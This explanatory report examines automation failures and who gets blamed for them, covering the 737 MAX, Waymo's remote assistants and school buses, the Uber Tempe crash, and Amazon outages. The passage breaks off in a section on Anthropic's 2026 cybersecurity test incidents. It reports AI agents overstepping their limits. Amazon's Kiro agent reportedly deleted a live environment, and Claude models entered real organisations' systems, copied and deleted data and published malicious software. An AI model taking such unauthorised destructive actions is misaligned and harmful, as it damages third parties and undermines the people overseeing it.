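Warning signs also appeared before certification. In 2016, a Boeing test pilot wrote in messages that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator session. His lawyer later blamed the simulator, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022, so the messages are weak evidence that he knew the aircraft itself was dangerous.

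The NTSB criticised the design assumptions in 2019 and the Ethiopian crew's performance in 2022. These criticisms can both be right, because designers should expect some mistakes that a well-trained crew could avoid. Bainbridge had made a related point about operators who must suddenly take over a process they have only been monitoring. The MAX pilots were already flying by hand, but they had to diagnose a system they did not know existed.

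### A backup without a failure rate

KNKT pointed out that the standard safety analysis leaves human error out of its probability calculations, even though manufacturers often rely on the crew to contain a failure. The effect of this omission is easy to see in a simple formula:

accident rate = rate of sensor failures × share of crews that fail to recover

Suppose the sensor in use fails once in a million hours, as KNKT estimated. If every crew recovers, there are no accidents. If one crew in ten does not, there is a fatal crash every 10 million hours, a rate 100 times the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To meet that limit, no more than one crew in a thousand could fail to recover.

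Boeing's tests, especially without the alarms, could not have shown that crews were this reliable. These investigations identified three crews that faced the fault, and two of them lost their aircraft. If crews had failed one time in a thousand, the chance of at least two crashes in three such flights would have been about three in a million. Three flights are too few to estimate the real rate, and other crews may have recovered without any record, but two crashes in three flights are very hard to reconcile with near-perfect pilots.

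Boeing rated a dangerous failure as mild because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly. That rating removed the need for the analyses and the second sensor that might have made the aircraft safe. The pilots did provide a defence, as the flight from Denpasar showed, but in its paperwork Boeing treated that defence as nearly perfect, which hid the hazard in MCAS from the people whose job was to find it.

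### What changed afterwards

In September 2019, the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that they dealt with the gap between how pilots were assumed to react and how they actually reacted, and did not analyse what the individual pilots had done. The Board wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alarms that a fault could set off, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It asked the FAA to require the same for other airliners and to alert foreign regulators.

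The remaining four recommendations addressed two longer-term problems. The FAA was to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that the existing methods for assessing human error were unsatisfactory. The FAA was also to set standards for cockpit systems that identify the most urgent action during multiple alarms, and then require such systems.

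The MAX was grounded for 20 months, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*, and for longer in some countries. By the time the FAA cleared it to fly in November 2020, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stop operating if they disagreed too much. MCAS now activates only once for each high reading and cannot move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. Boeing also restored the missing sensor warning. Pilots must now complete simulator training on the MAX, including practice with MCAS and manual trim, a requirement Boeing had designed MCAS partly to avoid.

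Congress changed the certification process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Boeing employees had done much of the MAX's certification on the FAA's behalf, and KNKT found that the agency had not supervised them closely enough. Under the Act, the FAA must review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour behind critical design features before it can delegate decisions on them. The Act also requires manufacturers to disclose more about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. In August 2024, the FAA separately updated its safety assessment rules, with stricter treatment of failures that can remain hidden until a second one occurs.

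The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial. The company admitted in January 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to compensate airlines. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight because workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it, a manufacturing error unrelated to MCAS. Prosecutors then decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, but they reached a new settlement, and a judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

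One part of the 2020 law reflected the NTSB's concern about multiple alarms. From the end of 2022, it barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without a modern alerting system that helps crews decide what to do first. The 737 has no such system, and two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, still lacked certification. Congress exempted them in December 2022.

In return, Boeing must add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker, and airlines must fit both to the MAX aircraft they already fly. Airlines have until three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, which it had not done by the start of 2026.

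## Robotaxis and the people who assist them remotely

The 737 MAX pilots had to notice a failure by themselves and take over within seconds. At Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, remote assistants instead advise driverless cars from an office. The software can send them a question when a situation is unclear, but they do not steer.

On 12 January 2026, one of these assistants gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin, Texas, according to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., the bus had stopped to pick up students on an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended its two stop arms (folding stop signs on the driver's side). An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

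Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus that morning without crashing, although Texas law forbids drivers to pass a bus showing these signals.

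This was a near miss, and the assistant's reply was close to an approval error. However, the prompt was a factual question with no mention of driving on, so the assistant may not have realised that answering "No" would let the car proceed.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its account was still preliminary in September 2026. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

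### School buses before and after the recall

Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses for months by then. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reported six cases in that city since May 2025, the latest on 11 November. The Austin school district counted 19 after its school year began, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In one of the Austin cases, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

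NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a Waymo car with no safety operator on board drove around a stopped bus. According to NHTSA (2025), the car passed the bus's extended crossing arm, near students who were getting off, and then the stop arm on the other side. The agency thought similar earlier incidents were highly likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

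Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, a car yielding to a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so Waymo's engineers had in effect created a latent condition by changing a different part of the software.

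The first event Waymo traced to this fault occurred on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, after noticing that cars were passing buses more often, and the company installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Every affected car already had the new software by then, so the recall required no further work. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

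The August release may not explain every case. Atlanta's count goes back to May, and any incident before the release must have had another cause. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin district told NHTSA of five incidents in November that occurred after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the fix, since the rollout took until 17 November, but that cannot explain the incident in January.

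The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. In an email on 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it had done so (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to Koopman, Waymo refused the district's request. It would have lost just over eight hours of business each school day, including the rush hours. Koopman suggests two alternatives, putting safety drivers in the cars or using the online services that track school buses to avoid the buses. Any of these measures would have reduced the cars' authority in the situation they were handling badly, before engineers had found every cause.

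On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency found "a majority" of the incidents came after the date of the fix. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

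The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose that cars passed 18 buses in the nine weeks before the fix and 24 in the thirty school weeks after it. Then 57% of the incidents came after the fix, but the weekly number fell from two to 0.8. The fleet's mileage also roughly doubled over the winter, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. These counts are hypothetical because the real total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing.

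Waymo's reply is also weaker evidence than it seems, because police or schools can issue a citation only if somebody records the violation. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas in Atlanta a witness had to see the violation. Schools were also closed for part of the time since March.

Waymo said that its cars did better than human drivers at school buses after the November fix, but Koopman's rough calculation suggests that their record was perhaps ten times worse. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a local station that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, as Education Week (2026) reported. Settling the dispute would require counts of how often a car met a bus with its signals on and how often it drove past. Human drivers did badly on East Oltorf Street, where five other vehicles passed the same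 bus, but a rate can't be calculated from one street on one morning.

### What the assistant's error leaves unexplained

It would be accurate to say that human error sent a robotaxi past a school bus. The software had at first done better than the drivers around it, stopping the car and sending a prompt to a remote assistant for help. The correct answer to the prompt was yes, and the car would presumably have stayed where it was if the assistant had given that answer.

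The prompt may have contributed because it combined two questions, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have been an answer to either one. The NTSB has not yet published what images the assistant saw, how long he or she looked at them, or how many other requests were waiting.

The car's response to the answer needs explaining too. Waymo says its software can reject an assistant's advice, but on this occasion one word was enough to set the car moving again. A car that waits too long only holds up traffic, while one that leaves too soon could hit a child. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car drives past what may be a school bus. The second would have to answer without seeing the first reply, or he or she might defer to it, as the nurse at UCSF deferred to the doctor and the pharmacist.

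Retraining the assistant would not have prevented the earlier incidents as Waymo describes them, because the recall filing attributes them to the software's own calculation and does not mention an assistant. A person who sees only the situations the software flags cannot correct it when it is wrong but confident enough to flag nothing. NHTSA has not published the causes of the incidents that occurred after the fix, so nobody outside the investigation can tell how many involved bad advice, the old fault, or some other cause.

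### One assistant for every 43 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one assistant for roughly 43 cars. The 70 include a US team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer people answer routine questions, but some of the 3,000 cars are presumably parked or charging at any moment.

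Waymo says its assistants do not monitor the cars continuously and only respond to requests. A ratio of 43 cars to one assistant would be alarming if they had to watch the cars, because nobody can follow 43 video feeds at once. When assistants only respond to requests, their workload depends not only on the ratio but also on how often each car sends a request. If each of the 43 cars sent one request a day, an assistant would receive fewer than two an hour. If each sent one every ten minutes, the assistant would receive one every 14 seconds.

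Waymo's other figures roughly limit how much remote help each ride can use. The company provides over 400,000 rides a week, and 70 assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or about one hour for every 34 rides. An assistant who spent 30 seconds on one question per ride would be busy for 17 minutes of each hour. Five such questions per ride would require 85 minutes of work per hour, so the cars either send fewer questions than that or get quicker answers.

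Even the number of requests would not be enough to judge the quality of the oversight. An assistant with plenty of time may still answer carelessly if the cars are nearly always right that nothing is wrong. An outsider would also need to know how long a car waits for an answer, how often the answer is wrong, and how often the software rejects a wrong answer. According to the Austin report, an assistant gave a wrong answer and the car acted on it, but one case does not indicate how often that happens.

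### What the companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sought some of these figures by sending 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report also doesn't include rates of wrong answers by the assistants.

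Most of the companies supplied figures for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between a car and an assistant. Typical one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds, and Zoox reported 333. Aurora and Tesla provided no figures.

The report warns that companies are setting their own safety limits for latency. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. A remote driver has to react to what a moving car is doing at that instant. Tesla said its remote staff can drive this way at up to 10 mph. An assistant who answers a question about a stopped bus needs far longer to read the question than the signal takes to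 arrive, so the total time between request and answer matters more than the latency.

Markey also found that Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, about half of its assistants work in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this a serious risk because traffic rules differ between countries, and it asks whether the assistant in the Austin case held an American licence. The question is reasonable for the workforce as a whole, but that assistant was in Michigan, so a foreign licence or a long-distance connection is unlikely to explain what happened.

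According to the report, every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox said its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". In Austin, however, a Waymo car followed advice that conflicted with reality. This was one failure by one company, but it shows that the software can fail to reject bad advice. In the replies quoted in the report, no company said how often this happens.

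Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and said he was preparing legislation. In his report, he presents evidence and argues for regulation, but some of his claims go beyond the evidence. For instance, he treats frequent requests for help as a sign that a car is not truly autonomous. A car that requests help often may be less capable, but its designers may also have set it to do so whenever there is slight doubt. A company could lower its reported request rate by making its cars request help less often, which could make them more dangerous. The request rate is therefore useful mainly alongside the number of times a car should have requested help and did not.

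### The operator in the Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator on board, Rafaela Vasquez, was there only to monitor the road and take control if the software failed. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

According to the NTSB's final report, adopted in November 2019, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of her previous movements, so it could not predict her path properly.

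About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid emergency stops for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while its software was driving, to prevent the two systems from interfering with each other. Uber relied on the operator to brake hard in an emergency, yet the car gave her no warning until about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

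In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, removing someone who might have helped. The remaining operator had to stay alert alone in a car that usually drove without her help, the kind of monitoring Bainbridge had warned about. Cameras inside the car recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of operators, and lack of measures against the complacency that automation produces, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision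 to cross where she did and weak state oversight of testing as contributing factors.

The criminal case did not trace the causes of the crash as far back. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The two outcomes do not contradict each other, because prosecutors had to decide whether they could prove a crime by a particular defendant, which is a narrower question than how to prevent the next death. But someone who knew only about the conviction would not know about the delayed braking or the missing second operator.

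When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Either change could have helped prevent a crash even if another operator had looked at a phone.

Waymo's remote assistants do not have to stay alert for hours with nothing to do, because the car sends a request when it needs their help. But this also means they cannot notice something the software failed to detect. Vasquez could have seen Herzberg without any help from the car if she had been looking, whereas a remote assistant in Michigan would have known about Herzberg only if the car had sent a request.

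### The crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars have a good crash record. Unlike the 94% figure for driver error, this record comes from driverless cars in ordinary traffic. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

The main difficulty was that automated-car companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside in a parking lot, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of every reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They started with 977 separate incidents and removed those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or happened while a person was driving. Of the remaining 736, they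 considered 159 serious enough to report. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes with no one at the wheel. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes adequate mileage data.

| Crashes per million miles, excluding freeways | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
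| Crashes with a known injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the overall result, since the 95% confidence interval puts Waymo's crash rate 60% to 75% below the human rate. The mix of cities does not explain it either. Human drivers covering the same miles in each city at the local human crash rate would have had about 190 crashes, while Waymo had 64, about two-thirds fewer.

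The difference varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on just two Waymo crashes.

The results for rarer kinds of crash are much less certain. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than human drivers, but the confidence interval extends from about 60% lower to nearly four times higher. They had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 in that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have roughly a one-in-three chance of having none.

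Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which partly explains the low injury rate. The researchers could not match the two groups by time of day, and deciding which incidents a reasonable person would report is subjective. They also caution that crashing less often than people does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the results held "on a limited scale".

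These figures come from cars that could request remote assistance, so they do not show how the software would perform without it. They also leave out the school bus incidents, because passing a bus without hitting anyone is not a crash and because the data end in December 2024, eight months before the software release that Waymo blamed in its recall. Koopman argues that if the behaviour was new in autumn 2025, the miles driven by earlier software did not predict how safe the cars would be around buses.

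A commenter on Koopman's article asked whether to accept cars that do worse in a few rare situations if they prevent many deaths overall. The answer is probably yes if the only alternative is to reject the cars. But a company can often keep most of the benefit by restricting its cars where they do badly, as the Austin district proposed.

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after several had entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the United States and filed a recall, but it was still developing the fix. The IIHS comparison had excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study.

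## An Amazon outage and the dispute over user error

Waymo told its regulator that a change to its own software had sent cars past school buses. Amazon, by contrast, blamed "user error" for an outage in December 2025 that some of its employees attributed to an AI agent. Nobody was hurt, and the service that failed was minor. Both explanations may be true, and Amazon made the tool, employed the engineer and controlled the permissions.

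The outage happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents computing power and software to other companies. Outsiders have no investigation report like those on the Boeing crashes, so they must rely on Amazon's statements and on what unnamed employees told the Financial Times.

### Two accounts of one outage

Amazon published its account on 20 February 2026, a day after the newspaper's report. It said the disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. Storage, databases and computing kept working, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The company blamed a "misconfigured role". In AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can use, so this would be a configuration error. Amazon also told the newspaper that the engineer involved had "broader permissions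 than expected", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report, in which four people described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own programming agent, make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the collection of servers, software and settings that a service runs on. Rebuilding one can be a sensible way to clear a fault and does little harm on a test copy that nobody else is using, but on a live service, customers may have nothing to use until the rebuilding is finished.

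The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

Much of this is compatible with Amazon's account. A role with too many permissions could have let the agent delete something it should not have been able to delete. Amazon called the outage brief but did not say how long it lasted. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

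The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had contributed to at least two outages. The Decoder links the second to Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding tool, while Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* links it to Kiro. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It then wrote that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The company therefore seems to accept that the incident happened but dispute where.

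Both sides have reasons to favour their own version. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, as GeekWire points out, so it has a lot to lose if people think the agent deletes live systems. Some employees may resent the tool, since Amazon steered its engineers towards it when they would rather have used a rival, according to Gizmodo. But Amazon does sometimes blame its own software. Engadget reports that it attributed a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 to a bug in its automation.

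### Whether a person would have done the same

Amazon argued that the same problem could have occurred with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It called AI's involvement a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

People can cause outages when they have enough access. In February 2017, an AWS engineer following an established procedure mistyped a command meant to remove a few servers from the company's storage service in Virginia. The command removed far more, and many websites stopped working properly for about four hours. But testing Amazon's argument about the December outage requires asking two separate questions.

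The outage probably would not have happened with correct permissions. If the role had not allowed anyone to delete a live environment, AWS would have refused the agent's command. If the change had needed a second person's approval, that person could have stopped it. "User error" is a fair description to that extent, but it leaves unclear whose error it was. The engineer running the agent may have set up the role, or may have received it from someone else without knowing how much it allowed.

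There may have been another human error. Amazon says that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action". If so, either somebody had changed the default, which could be a second configuration error, or somebody approved the deletion, which would be an approval error. Amazon has not publicly said which happened. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was approving each step.

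Amazon's argument establishes only that a person with the same wrong permissions could have done the same thing, not that a person would have. The engineer in 2017 made a slip, removing more servers than intended, whereas Kiro, if the employees are right, carried out the action it had selected. An engineer with the same access might also have rebuilt the environment, perhaps after mistaking it for a test copy, but might instead have made a smaller repair, waited for a quiet hour or asked a colleague.

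To judge which was more likely, an outsider would need to know what fault Kiro was trying to repair, whether it had any sign that the environment was live, and whether it considered a less drastic fix. Amazon's internal postmortem may contain the answers, but an investigator who accepted the misconfigured role as a sufficient explanation would have no reason to look for them.

Gizmodo replies to Amazon that a person could have made the same error, but didn't. That is true, but showing that agents make such errors more often than people requires error rates, not a single outage. Suppose that engineers carry out 100,000 repairs a year using roles that wrongly allow them to delete live environments, and that they mistakenly choose to delete one once in 100,000 repairs. AWS should expect one such outage a year. If agents do the same work and make that mistake once in 10,000 repairs, AWS should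 expect ten. The permissions are equally wrong in both cases, and Amazon could truthfully say that a person might have caused any of the outages, but the switch to agents would have caused nine of the ten. Amazon's statement that it has seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes is therefore relevant, but Amazon published no figures with it.

AWS's advice to customers suggests that people and agents should not have the same permissions. In an April 2026 post on its security blog, AWS explained that developers often have broad permissions because their judgement acts as a safeguard. For example, a developer may be allowed to delete any stored file but knows which ones matter. An agent that inherits those permissions works without that judgement and can send thousands of commands in seconds. In one of the post's examples, an agent mistakes live data for temporary files and deletes it.

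AWS therefore recommends assuming that an agent may use any permission it has, and giving it a narrower role than a person would get. In separate guidance, AWS lists sharing roles between agents and people as a sign of the lowest maturity level in managing agents' permissions. By these standards, giving Kiro the engineer's permissions was a mistake even if all of them were appropriate for the engineer. This weakens Amazon's claim that AI's involvement was a coincidence, because whether permissions are correct depends partly on who or what uses them.

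Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that Amazon's engineers authorised Kiro to help with coding, but nobody authorised it to judge that deleting a live environment was the right repair. A user may approve dozens of individually harmless operations without agreeing to their combined result, so Huang wants oversight to cover outcomes as well as single steps. That would be useful for an agent that does damage gradually. The reported Kiro deletion seems to need a simpler safeguard, because deleting a live environment is a single recognisable operation that AWS could have blocked.

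### What peer review would check

After the outage, AWS introduced staff training and several other safeguards. It has emphasised mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. This requirement goes well beyond correcting one engineer's role, and implies that AWS had a latent condition in which one person's mistake could reach a live service without anyone else checking it.

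The Decoder thinks that requiring a second reviewer fits poorly with the claim of simple user error. But second reviewers are a standard defence against human mistakes, so Amazon could have introduced the rule while sincerely believing that the agent was irrelevant.

Amazon's phrase could also describe two different checks. If colleagues review who gets access to live systems, they are checking a person's settings, and they might have noticed the misconfigured role before the agent started work. If they review each change before it goes ahead, they are also checking the agent's choice. To stop the deletion, the reviewer would have had to know that it was planned and that the environment was live. If the request described only a repair to Cost Explorer, the reviewer might well have approved it. Approval fatigue could also weaken this check if nearly all the changes were harmless.

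Some outside engineers would rather restrict access than add reviewers. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. AWS restricted its own tool after the 2017 outage, making it remove servers more slowly and preventing it from going below a safe minimum. A similar limit on what an agent can delete would work even if the reviewer was careless.

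Lax review also happens outside Amazon. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. The survey came from SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool, and did not cover commands on live systems.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which an automated system fails and the blame falls on someone who had limited control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. One of her examples was Three Mile Island, and the prosecuted Uber operator is a more recent candidate.

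The Amazon case fits this description in some ways. If the newspaper's sources are right, the engineer had little control over what the agent did once it was running unsupervised. Amazon was also encouraging its staff to use such tools, and reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. By blaming the user, the company also defended a product it sells.

The case does not fit in other ways. Someone at Amazon set the permissions, and someone let the agent make changes without a second approval. Those people had real control before the work began, when they could have limited what the agent could damage, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible for those choices. Amazon also did not publicly name or criticise an individual. The "user error" it described could equally be a failure by the managers who allowed engineers to give their permissions to an agent.

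How well Elish's term applies therefore depends on who chose the tool, the permissions and the approval settings. An engineer who was told to use Kiro and received an overly broad role from another team would be close to the operators she had in mind, but an engineer who created the role and turned off the approval requests would not.

### The retail outages of March 2026

A similar dispute arose the following month over Amazon's shopping website, which is separate from AWS. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four serious incidents in one week. On 5 March, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for a meeting about the incidents, and reported that the original listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of failures going back to the third quarter of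 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, but the deletion alone doesn't show whether Amazon was hiding a cause or correcting a mistake.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept because an AI tool supplied the advice.

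Still, people can make this mistake without AI. The Nokia staff who locked the Optus gateway had also chosen an outdated procedure. But an engineer who opens an old wiki page may notice its date, which an AI tool's summary may leave out. Amazon also partly blamed its own systems this time, because they had let the engineer's error affect more than it should have.

The reported losses support Amazon's emphasis on process. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, links Amazon's AI assistant Q to an outage on 2 March that lost about 120,000 orders. The outage on 5 March lost 6.3 million, roughly fifty times as many, after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. If the 2 March outage was the incident that Amazon connected with AI tools, the larger one came from skipping that process and did not involve AI.

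Roytburg reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technology, acknowledged that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established. He announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important systems. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary rules for about 335 systems, with extra approvals, more documentation and automated reliability checks. NDTV reports that two people must review each change.

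Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it was not true that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Its denial is consistent with the reported rules, which depend on the system an engineer is changing, not on whether the engineer used AI.

The 90 days would have ended around June 2026. Even if outages became rarer during that time, that would not show whether people or AI tools had caused the earlier ones, since two reviewers can catch mistakes made by either.

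## Anthropic's 2026 test intrusions: from wrong setting to model behaviour

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests that should have had no internet connection. It mainly blamed the way people had set up the tests. On 9 September, it reported a fourth case and concluded that the models had also behaved badly. These events were more serious than the Kiro outage, which Amazon attributed to user error. Anthropic also published much of the evidence, while Amazon published little that would let an outsider test its claim.

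Both accounts come from Anthropic, which built the models and had reasons to favour either one. Customers will find a wrong setting less alarming than a model that attacks strangers. But Anthropic also wants AI companies to slow down together, and it cites the incidents to support that.

### What happened in the tests

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a common way to measure hacking skill. The tester creates a fictional company on a private network, hides secret text (the "flag") on one of its machines, and tells the model to break in and find it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an outside firm, Irregular, provided the test environments. To measure what the models could do, Anthropic ran them without the filters that block hacking in its released products.

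Seven runs reached real organisations. Each lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | What it did | How it described the situation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | Entered an outside party's system, changed settings and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | A real company taking part in the exercise | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
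| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered one security firm's database | A simulation | The session timed out while it was preparing more |
| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's systems | A copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |

Anthropic considers the Opus 4.7 runs the most damaging. The 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's software probably all belonged to security firms that install new software to inspect it. The models were all still looking for the flag, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them had a goal of its own, worked with other agents or hid what it had done.

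Three of the four models had also had problems with their intended targets. Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its target. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 had accidentally disconnected its target from the network.

### The mistakes people made

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but does not explain what each company had understood. Neither knew that the machines could reach the internet. This was a configuration error. Like the relay setting at Niagara, it caused no visible trouble until something exposed it.

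The written instructions for each test, called the prompt, made the error worse. They told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when it could reach real systems outside the test. They also set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

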